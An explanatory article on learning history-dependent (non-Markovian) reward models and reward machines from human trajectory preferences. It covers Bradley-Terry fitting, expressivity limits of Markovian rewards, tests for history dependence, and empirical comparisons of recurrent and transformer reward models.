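# Learning history-dependent rewards and reward machines from trajectory preferences

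## What a reward model learns from comparisons of trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write the reward as a formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, researchers therefore ask people to compare examples of behaviour and fit a function, called the reward model, to their answers. The agent then trains on the reward model's output.

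Most reward models score each step of behaviour by itself and add up the scores. This works badly for goals that depend on order or timing. For example, reaching a door may be worth something only if the agent picked up a key first. A history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward lets the score of one step depend on earlier steps.

### States, trajectories and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a). The process is called Markov because, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect the next state or the reward. A full specification also includes a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later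 rewards less weight.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a continuous piece of one. The return is the total reward along a trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it with discounting, as the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ). Work on comparisons usually sets γ to 1, and "return" below means this undiscounted sum. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and the agent seeks the one with the highest expected return. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action (some definitions add the next state).

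### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that most later work builds on. A policy acts in a simulated environment and produces trajectories. The program picks pairs of trajectory segments, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, and the program discards the pairs that the person declines to compare. The program fits a neural network, the reward model, to the choices collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards the network predicts.

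All of this runs at the same time, so people keep judging the current policy's behaviour. When the researchers instead collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. With comparisons collected throughout training, agents trained on 700 human choices per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which the researchers had no hand-written reward, from another 900 choices gathered in under an hour.

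Fitting a reward to choices needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, the chance that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(τ₂) − G(τ₁))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

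The reward model is fitted by minimising a cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice, and a tie counts as half a choice for each trajectory. Minimising the total loss finds the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

The formula assumes that a judge's chance of error depends only on how close the two returns are, but real judges also err for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a coefficient that multiplies the difference in returns to represent how reliable a judge is. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges whose errors depend on features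 of the clips, such as judges who err more when two clips look alike. In some of these settings, a leading method for filtering out bad labels did significantly worse than it does with uniformly random errors.

### The additive assumption

The Bradley-Terry formula takes two returns as input but doesn't specify how to compute them. The standard reward model adds the assumption that a function r scores each state-action pair on its own, and that a segment's return is the sum of those scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return, and found that nearly all the recent work they reviewed assumes that people choose by it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still start from the same sum, logistic formula and loss in *PrefO2O*, a method for carrying preferences over from one robot task to another.

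The predicted return therefore doesn't depend on the order of the steps in a segment, as long as each step keeps its own state and action. The judge, however, watches the steps in order. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips yielded more information per comparison, and that in Atari games they were often easier to judge because they gave more context. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefMoE* that scoring each state and action independently is still the most common approach, but that human preferences often depend on temporal context. In one of their examples, from simulated walking, a burst of high joint velocity can look good in isolation but be the start of a fall.

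Christiano and colleagues knew about this restriction. Their Atari reward model takes the last four observations as input instead of one. They suggest in a footnote that the reward could in general depend on the whole sequence of observations, and that a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from step to step, could model it.

The partial-return model can also fit human preferences poorly when no step's reward depends on the past, because it may be wrong about how people compare segments. Knox and colleagues keep the reward Markovian but assume that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the only penalty in either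 clip is for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second. In the researchers' grid-world experiment, the regret model predicted human choices better than partial return did.

### The key-then-door example

A very small world isolates the part that does depend on the past. Each step is one of three symbols: k (the agent picks up a key), d (the agent is at the door) or o (anything else). A trajectory is worth 1 if some d comes after some k, and 0 otherwise. So "kd", "kod" and "dkd" are worth 1, while "dk" and "dd" are worth 0. "kdd" is also worth only 1, because the second visit to the door adds nothing. An agent can visit the door without the key, but that visit is worth nothing.

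A Bradley-Terry judge comparing "kd" with "dk" prefers "kd" with probability 0.731, because its return is higher by 1. An undiscounted additive model whose reward depends only on the current symbol assigns both strings the return r(k) + r(d), so it predicts 0.5 whatever values r takes.

On this pair the additive model's expected loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.582 for a model that knows the true returns, and neither more labels nor a larger network will narrow the gap, since the information is missing from the input. A policy trained on such a reward inherits the blindness: if the door happens to be nearer than the key, the learned reward gives the agent no reason to fetch the key first. (Discounting can break the tie between these two strings, but no discount factor makes an additive model fit the example as a whole.)

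### Adding a hidden state

The obvious repair is to let the reward know whether the agent has the key. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, put this in general form. Alongside the visible state there is a hidden state h, a running summary of the history. It starts at a fixed value h₀, and each step updates it:

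G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The function δ updates the hidden state h. Here the reward depends on hₜ, which summarises the steps before t. Early and colleagues make it depend on the updated value hₜ₊₁ instead. The choice makes little difference, except that their convention sometimes requires h to take an extra value. Three values are enough for key-then-door. Each cell below gives the new hidden state and the reward for the step.

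| Hidden state before the step | Step is k | Step is d | Step is o |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | key, 0 | no key, 0 | no key, 0 |
| key | key, 0 | finished, 1 | key, 0 |
| finished | finished, 0 | finished, 0 | finished, 0 |

Starting from "no key", the string "kd" earns 0 and then 1. The string "dk" earns 0 twice and leaves the agent with an unused key. The third value exists only to stop the agent from collecting the reward again at every later visit. One of Early and colleagues' test tasks needs only "key" and "no key". In that task, an agent moves around a square and has to enter a key zone before a treasure zone, after which it earns a reward for every step it spends with the treasure. The visible state is the agent's position, which doesn't show whether it has been to the key zone.

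If h is the entire history so far, the formula can represent any assignment of values to whole trajectories. Each step's reward is then the change in value that the step causes, and these changes add up to the trajectory's value, apart from a constant that cancels in comparisons. The substantive claim is that a small h is enough, here one with three values for strings of any length.

The fixed starting value also causes a practical problem because it describes the beginning of a trajectory, whereas the standard loop compares clips from the middle of one. If a clip starts at the door, the agent may or may not already have the key, so the clip alone doesn't determine the reward for the visit. Early and colleagues avoid this problem by learning from labels on whole trajectories.

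### Making the reward Markovian again

Once h is available, the pair (s, h) can serve as the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The next s depends only on the current s and a, the next h only on the current h, s and a, and the reward only on the current s, h and a. Standard algorithms can therefore train a policy.

The idea goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They took it as evident that a rich enough state can encode history, and saw designing such a state by hand as the hard part. Their main result is an algorithm that builds the enlarged process automatically from a logical description of the rewarded behaviour. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) explain that every sequence of states in the original process corresponds to exactly one sequence in the enlarged process, with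 the same probabilities and the same rewards. An optimal policy for the enlarged process therefore translates back into an optimal, history-dependent policy for the original. Their example has two states and gives a reward only the first time a condition holds. Adding one bit to record whether the condition has held before turns the two states into four.

The enlarged process can have as many states as the original multiplied by the number of values of h, and many algorithms slow down as the number of states grows. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a trade-off between the effort of finding a compact h and the effort of solving the larger problem that results from a crude one.

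Both papers start from a reward that somebody has already specified. A preference learner has only labels, from which it must estimate R, the update rule δ and the starting value h₀ together. The policy also needs h, because an agent without its own memory cannot otherwise tell whether to head for the key or the door. Early and colleagues therefore place their learned model between the agent and the environment, where it supplies both the reward and the current hidden state.

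A further condition is that the hidden state may depend on events but must not influence them. If the key physically unlocked the door, it would affect where the agent can go, and the task would belong to the wider and harder class of partially observable decision processes.

### What the hidden state stands for

Early and colleagues interpret h in two ways. It can be a fact about the world that the judge notices but the state description omits, like the key. Or it can be something in the judge's mind, such as a mood or a bias in how memory sums up an experience.

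The peak-end rule is a well-studied example of such a bias. People tend to rate a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis, describes one of the experiments that first demonstrated this. Subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, though less so. They then chose which trial to repeat. A judge who adds up discomfort must choose the short trial, because the long one contains all of its pain and more, but a judge who follows the peak-end rule prefers the long one, because it has the same peak and a milder end. A hidden state with two numbers, the worst pain so far and the latest pain, is enough to model the peak-end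 judge.

The two readings are mathematically equivalent, and Early and colleagues call the choice between them a matter of taste. The choice matters more when deciding how the agent should use the result. A policy that keeps track of the key does what the judge wants, but a travel planner that has learned the peak-end rule from customers' star ratings might neglect most of the holiday and spend the budget on the last day. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise the reward with or without the bias. They argue that the reward model has to include the bias either way, and it is hard to see how anyone could remove a bias that the model had never represented.

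There are three main ways to represent h. In Early and colleagues' models, h is a vector of numbers inside a recurrent network, which learns from labels what to store and how to update it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, represent h as the current state of a finite-state machine, like the three-row table above. Bacchus and colleagues start from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent is at the door and had the key earlier", and work out from them what h must record.

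## Preferences that no reward on the current state can express

With discounting, an additive reward can distinguish "kd" from "dk" because the earlier step has more weight. Ruling out discounted rewards as well requires one more comparison.

### Two comparisons that contradict each other

Let γ lie strictly between 0 and 1. The judge prefers "kd" to "dk", so the reward must satisfy

r(k) + γr(d) > r(d) + γr(k).

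This rearranges to (1 − γ)(r(k) − r(d)) > 0, so r(k) must be greater than r(d). The judge is also indifferent between "kkd" and "kdd", which are both worth 1. That requires

r(k) + γr(k) + γ²r(d) = r(k) + γr(d) + γ²r(d).

The first and last terms cancel, which leaves r(k) = r(d). No reward on the current symbol meets both conditions.

The resulting errors can be large. With γ = 0.9, a reward that correctly gives "kd" a 0.731 probability of being preferred to "dk" must have r(k) − r(d) = 10. The returns of "kkd" and "kdd" then differ by 9, so the model predicts that the judge prefers "kkd" with probability 0.9999, when the true probability is 0.5.

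A different pair of comparisons also covers the undiscounted case. Preferring "kd" to "ko" requires r(d) to be greater than r(o), while indifference between "od" and "oo" requires them to be equal. In general, an additive reward ranks two continuations the same way whatever came before them, but in key-then-door, going to the door is better than doing nothing only after getting a key.

Some definitions let a Markovian reward depend on the next state too, and such a reward could simply pay for the step from k to d. Separating the two events defeats it. The string "okodo" is worth 1 and "odoko" is worth 0, but both contain the same four transitions: o to k, k to o, o to d and d to o. (Discounting doesn't help here either. The indifferent pair is then "okokodo" and "okododo", and the algebra is the same.)

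### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the question in general. They fix an environment with finitely many states and actions, including its transitions, discount factor and starting state, and ask whether any Markovian reward captures a given task. They define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal, while every other policy must be worse.
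- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave pairs unranked.

Human comparisons of trajectories supply information of the third kind.

A small example shows that Markovian rewards can fail under all three definitions. The agent passes through two states and can take action a or b in each. It should use each action in exactly one state, so "ab" and "ba" are good and "aa" and "bb" are bad. The returns of the two good trajectories have the same sum as the returns of the two bad ones, because both sums contain the same four rewards with the same discounts. A Markovian reward therefore cannot give both good trajectories higher returns than both bad ones.

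The argument for policies is similar. If both good policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each of the two states, so every combination is optimal, including the two bad ones. Abel and colleagues add that no change to the discount factor or to the transitions would let a reward make only the good policies optimal.

They also give a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markovian reward makes the four constant policies better than all others. Adding the previous move to the state would solve this, because the reward could then favor repeating it. Memory would not fix another of their counterexamples, which ranks one of two policies higher even though they differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

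### Finding a Markovian reward if one exists

For all three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable Markovian reward or shows that none exists. It relies on returns being linear in the reward. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the expected discounted number of visits to it. "This policy is better than that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and "these two are equally good" is a linear equation. The procedure then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to search for rewards that satisfy every inequality with a margin ε > 0.

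In the key-then-door example, the two comparisons become (1 − γ)x ≥ ε and γx = 0, where x = r(k) − r(d). The second gives x = 0, so the margin ε can only be zero, and the procedure reports that no reward fits both comparisons.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the task. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. A full ordering of policies can be enormous, however, because n states with m actions each allow mⁿ deterministic policies. If the reward may take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

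The procedure needs exact orderings as input. A judge who answers the same question differently on two days also makes the constraints impossible to satisfy, so a failure on raw human answers is weak evidence that the judge's preferences depend on history.

Abel and colleagues used the procedure to estimate how often Markovian rewards can express random tasks. Their default environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, with two policies per set by default. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and did not also have to tie with each other.

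Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples. But people's goals are rarely random sets of policies, so these shares are a poor guide to how often human preferences require a history-dependent reward.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three families of goals that people actually have. They treat a task as an ordering of all policies. They note that if a task only names one deterministic policy that ignores history, some Markovian reward always makes that policy optimal. They require the full ordering because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

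In a multi-objective task, the agent has several rewards, and a rule ranks policies by their expected returns. A Markovian reward can reproduce this ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a Markovian reward therefore cannot express the task of maximising the lowest return, giving one reward strict priority over another, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

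Skalse and Abate attribute this partly to memory, since an agent that wants to balance two rewards may need to know how much of each it already has. But memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose policy A always earns returns of 1 and 0 on two objectives, B always earns 0 and 1, and C tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them. If we rank policies by their worst expected return across the two objectives, C comes first with 0.5, while A and B get 0. Under any single reward, with or without history, C's expected return is the average of A's and B's, so no such reward can rank C above both.

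**Risk-sensitive tasks.** These tasks need a reward that depends on history. Economists often model caution by applying a concave function u to a payoff, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate asked whether, given a Markovian reward with return G, another Markovian reward could have the return u(G). They proved that if two Markovian rewards rank all infinite trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. This rules out any curved u, including the exponential, quadratic and logarithmic functions that economists commonly use.

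A short calculation shows what a history-dependent reward has to remember. Leave out discounting and let c be the reward accumulated so far. If the next step brings r, the transformed reward for that step must be

u(c + r) − u(c).

These amounts telescope to u(G) − u(0), as required. If u is a straight line, c cancels. If u is the square root, the first unit of reward is worth 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so the reward for the same step depends on c.

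The agent's best choice can depend on c as well. Skalse and Abate mention a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. With the square root and nothing accumulated, the safe option is better, at 2.24 against 1.66. With 100 already accumulated, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. A single number, c, is enough of a summary in both cases. (With discounting, the summary also needs the time.)

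Tree-shaped environments are an exception that supports the same reading. Only one path leads to each state, so the current state reveals the whole history and a Markovian reward can produce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate regard this as a minor exception, because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not carry over to another one.

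**Modal tasks** depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is to remain able to return to the starting state, whether or not the agent ever goes back. In any one environment, some Markovian reward orders the policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Such a reward would need information about the environment's transitions, which the agent's history provides only indirectly.

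### Enlarging the state

All these results assume a fixed definition of the state. But if the state is defined as the entire history, every history-dependent reward is Markovian. Text generation already works this way, since the state is all the text so far.

The reply matters for a long-running debate about the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents the result of Abel and colleagues as a limit on which goals Markovian rewards can express. This conclusion is narrower than saying the hypothesis fails, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the reward may depend on.

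Skalse and Abate review three papers (by Pitis, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and Bowling and colleagues) that seek exact conditions for a reward to exist. All three add axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which characterise people who maximise the expected value of some utility. The original axioms allow any utility over whole trajectories, including the one in key-then-door. Breaking a trajectory utility into rewards for single steps requires the additional axioms.

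Abel and colleagues accept that history-based rewards are sensible to consider, but set them aside because it is unclear whether the state should then change too, and because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Key-then-door has 59,049 ten-step strings, and a learner that treats each one as a separate state has no basis for generalising from one to another.

We therefore want the smallest summary of the history that still determines future rewards. Two histories can share a summary if every continuation adds the same value to both. By this test, key-then-door needs all three of its hidden values. The continuation "d" adds 1 after "k", but not after the empty history or "kd". The continuation "kd" distinguishes those two, since it adds 1 after the empty history and nothing after "kd". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) similarly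 describes reward machines as holding enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

Some goals need a summary of the history that can take more than a fixed number of values. If the agent should visit the door exactly as many times as it picked up a key, the summary must include a count with no upper limit. This summary is still compact, since the count is a single number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to handle counting and similar conditions.

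If the designer knows what is missing from the state, the simplest solution is to add it by hand. A simulator that models keys can report whether the agent has one, and no learning method will recover that information more reliably. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons. Training succeeded with their history-dependent reward model but failed with a Markovian one, which they attribute to the need to count rotations. A designer could have added a rotation counter, but only after working out that the judges cared about rotations. Learning a summary of the history makes most sense when nobody knows which feature is missing, or when the feature is in the judge's mind and no sensor can measure it.

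### How to test for history

The most direct test is to show a judge two trajectories with the same steps in a different order. An undiscounted Markovian reward predicts an even split on every such pair, whatever values it assigns to the steps. If the judge picks the trajectory that gets the key before the door 73.1% of the time, about 35 independent answers give roughly an 80% chance of rejecting the even split at the 5% level.

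In most environments the steps cannot be shuffled, because each state has to follow from the one before, but loops that start and end at the same state can be reordered. In one trajectory, the agent starts at a central point, makes a round trip to the key, and then makes a round trip to the door. The other trajectory contains the same two trips in reverse order. These are the strings "okodo" and "odoko" from earlier.

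Loops also rule out the explanation that someone might prefer a clip for its promising final state, regardless of history. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person's choice by the sum of rewards plus the value of the final state. When transitions are deterministic, the regret model of Knox and colleagues adds the change in state value from start to end to the sum of rewards. Two trajectories made of the same loops start and end in the same state, so both models also predict an even split.

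A judge who gives more weight to early or late events could still favour one order. The second comparison in the proof, between "okokodo" and "okododo", identifies such a judge, because someone whose preference comes from discounting prefers one of them, while someone who cares about having the key first is indifferent.

A second test uses ordinary comparisons. Researchers fit one model with access to history and one without, then measure how well each predicts held-out answers. Knox and colleagues ran a similar test, but compared partial return with regret. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people and used ten-fold cross-validation. The average held-out loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

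Their result also means that a history-dependent model could beat partial return just by approximating regret, which needs no history. A fair test therefore needs regret as a second baseline, as well as a control for network size and design. One option is to retrain the history-dependent network on shuffled steps. If its predictions are just as good, it was not using the order of the steps.

### What human labels show so far

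Few studies fit both Markovian and history-dependent reward models to the same human labels. Early and colleagues used labels computed from a known reward and left human labels to future work. Later papers, such as *PrefMMT* (2024), argue that Markovian rewards may miss the complexity of human preferences, but the argument alone is not a measurement of how much they miss.

Kim and colleagues made the best-known comparison. They fitted three reward models to the same human choices: a Markovian network, an LSTM, and their own transformer, in which each step's reward can depend on all earlier steps in the segment. The transformer also assigns each step a weight that depends on the whole segment. They supplied the labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 for each task. They then trained policies on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and scored those policies by the benchmark's own measure of success.

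In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) revisited two of the three task families, using the same human labels. They tuned the Markovian reward model more carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of the labelled segments. The table gives average scores for each family.

| Reward used for training | Maze navigation | Simulated locomotion | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
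| Recurrent, Kim and colleagues | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Transformer, Kim and colleagues | 49.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Markovian, Hejna and Sadigh | not tested | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

On locomotion and robot arms, better tuning alone raised the Markovian model's average above the transformer's. Scores varied widely between runs, so this doesn't establish that the Markovian model is better, but it removes most of the reason to attribute the transformer's original lead to its use of history. The recurrent model also had access to history, yet it did worse than the original Markovian model on robot arms and barely better in the mazes, which is further evidence against that explanation. Kim and colleagues also found that the transformer did well on computer-generated labels that followed a Markovian reward and so did not depend on history.

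That leaves the mazes, where the transformer's lead was largest. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected new labels from about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, and compared a Markovian model with a similar transformer. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues had used, and with the same policy-learning algorithm, the large gap disappeared. The Markovian model averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1.

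Other parts of the same study favour the transformer. Yuan and colleagues tested three policy-learning algorithms on three families of tasks, and the transformer had the higher average in eight of the nine combinations. Its largest lead was on locomotion, 71.8 to 51.9. The exception was also on locomotion, where it trailed 69.1 to 73.3 with the algorithm that gave the most consistent results overall. The authors suggest that the transformer is better at picking out key events. But because its advantage depends so much on the policy-learning algorithm, the results are weak evidence about how people judge.

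All three studies evaluate a reward model by the policy that results from it, which only indirectly measures whether the model fits human judgement. This method may even put history-dependent models at a disadvantage because, as Hejna and Sadigh point out, the usual policy-learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

The cold-water experiment on the peak-end rule is cleaner evidence, since subjects tended to choose the longer trial, which no sum of discomfort can explain. However, they were remembering their own pain, and it is uncertain how far the finding applies to someone comparing two short clips of a robot.

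## Recurrent reward models trained on episode labels

A recurrent reward model learns from labels both what information to retain and how to score each step, so nobody has to identify beforehand what the state leaves out. Early and colleagues built several such models and trained them on complete episodes, each labelled with a single number, its return.

### Trajectories as bags

The agent needs a reward at every step, but the labels describe whole trajectories. Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this mismatch. Its data consist of items, called instances, grouped into bags. Only the bags have labels, and the learner has to score the instances. For example, a microscope slide may be labeled "diseased" without any mark on the diseased region.

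In the classic version, every label is yes or no, and a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance, so the bag's label is the maximum of its instances' labels (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *The Weakest Link Tells It All*). Early and colleagues instead make the bag's label the sum of the instance labels, and they put the instances in order because earlier ones can affect the labels of later ones. A trajectory is a bag, its steps are the instances, and the unseen rewards are the instance labels. In key-then-door, the learner might see "okodo" with the label 1 and have to work out that the fourth step earned it.

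In the notation used earlier, with hats for estimated quantities, training looks for the reward function R̂, the update rule δ̂ and the starting value ĥ₀ that together minimise the squared error of the predicted return Ĝ over all labelled trajectories:

Σᵢ (G(τᵢ) − Ĝ(τᵢ))².

Without ĥ, this is the least-squares form of return decomposition, a family of methods for tasks that give reward only at the end of an episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) briefly reviews these methods. Like any additive model without memory, a model fitted this way assigns the same total reward to "kd" and "dk".

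### Four networks

Early and colleagues compare four designs. Each has a feature extractor, which turns a state-action pair into a vector xₜ, and a head, which turns a vector into a single number. Three put an LSTM (long short-term memory) between the two. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much old memory to keep and how much new input to add.

The baseline is a memoryless network, the standard additive reward model. Its head scores each xₜ separately, without an LSTM, and the predicted return is the sum of the scores.

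The whole-trajectory LSTM reads all the steps, and its head predicts the return from the final hidden state. The predicted return doesn't have to be a sum of step scores, so the model can combine the steps in any way. But it doesn't produce rewards for single steps, so the researchers recover them afterwards. They apply the head to the hidden state after every step, treat the output ĝₜ as the return so far, and take the reward to be ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁, with ĝ₀ = 0. These rewards add up to the final prediction.

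On "kod", the returns so far should be 0, 0 and 1, which give rewards of 0, 0 and 1. But if every training string has three symbols, the loss doesn't depend on the head's first two outputs. If those outputs are 7 and −4, the rewards are 7, −11 and 5, which still add up to 1 but would be useless for training an agent.

The step-reward LSTM avoids this by treating the head's output after each step as the reward and summing the rewards to predict the return, so every reward affects the training error. The drawback is that the head receives only the hidden state, which must therefore encode the current step as well as the history. In Early and colleagues' treasure task, the hidden state must encode both whether the agent has the key and whether it is currently in the treasure zone.

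The skip-connection LSTM appends xₜ to the hidden state before passing both to the head, so the hidden state only has to record whether the agent has the key.

### Giving the intermediate scores a meaning

The whole-trajectory LSTM resembles an older method, *RUDDER* (2018), which also turns differences between an LSTM's predictions into rewards. But RUDDER trains the LSTM to predict the episode's final return at every step, so the intermediate outputs do have a target. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still implements RUDDER, with an LSTM of 16 hidden units.

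A forecast of the final return splits the credit differently from a running total. Suppose half of the recorded key-then-door trajectories collect the key, and 60% of those go on to the door. Ignoring the effect of time running out, the forecast starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6 at the key and reaches 1 at the door. The key gets 0.3 of the credit and the door 0.4, whereas a running total gives everything to the door. Both splits fit the return labels equally well, though an agent may learn faster if it gets some reward at the key. *RUDDER* acknowledges that its LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences and that redistributing the reward can introduce spurious signals.

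Jia and colleagues ran into the problem of meaningless intermediate scores with language models. They wanted to find the first wrong step in a piece of mathematical reasoning, using only labels for whether the final answer was correct. The bag is the whole chain of reasoning, and each instance is a prefix, the chain up to a given step. The model estimates the probability pₜ that prefix t contains an error. When they used the largest pₜ as the prediction for the whole chain, the model soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix and a trivial value to all the others, because the last prefix contains the whole chain and is enough to predict the label.

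Jia and colleagues solve this with a weighted average of the probabilities, in which the weight of prefix t is proportional to exp(pₜ/α). Every prefix affects the loss, but prefixes that look wrong count for more. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weights are about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71, and the average is 0.67. A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α to a plain average. They report that the resulting model locates errors better than earlier methods that also learn from final answers alone.

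### Results on five tasks

For each of five tasks, Early and colleagues wrote a reward function, which they call the oracle, and computed every label from it. In the first four tasks, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and observes only its position.

- **Timer:** a treasure zone costs the agent 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone pays 1 per step but slides back and forth.
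- **Key:** the treasure zone pays 1 per step, but only once the agent has visited the key zone.
- **Charger:** the treasure zone pays the agent's charge level, which rises by 0.02 for every step in a charging zone, up to 1.
- **Lunar Lander:** a simulated spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and the agent observes eight numbers, such as height and speed.

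For each navigation task, the researchers generated 5,000 trajectories of random actions, limiting how many could have the same kind of outcome. They restricted the LSTMs' hidden states to two numbers, because they knew two were enough for every task, and trained each network ten times. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted return on held-out trajectories. For Lunar Lander, it covers only the best five runs and uses returns divided by 100.

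| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Whole-trajectory LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Step-reward LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

On Key, the return is the number of steps the agent spends in the treasure zone with the key. The root-mean-square error falls from about 2.8 steps without memory to 0.6 with the skip-connection LSTM. The whole-trajectory LSTM's error is slightly lower, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

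A preliminary experiment helps rule out the explanation that the memoryless network is too weak. In one toy dataset, each step shows a value and the position of a switch, and the reward is the value if the switch is on. The memoryless network did well on this dataset. In a second dataset, each step shows only whether someone has just pressed the switch, so the learner must keep track of whether it is on. The memoryless network failed on the second dataset, while the LSTMs with explicit step rewards succeeded.

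Models that predicted returns accurately did not always predict rewards accurately. On Timer, where every true reward is −1, 0 or 1, the rewards recovered from the whole-trajectory LSTM's partial returns had a squared error per step of 101.8, against 0.217 for the memoryless network, which cannot represent the task. The step-reward LSTM's reward error was also slightly higher than the memoryless network's, at 0.263, although its error on returns was 18 times smaller. The skip-connection LSTM had the lowest reward error on all five tasks, but its lead over the memoryless network on Lunar Lander was negligible.

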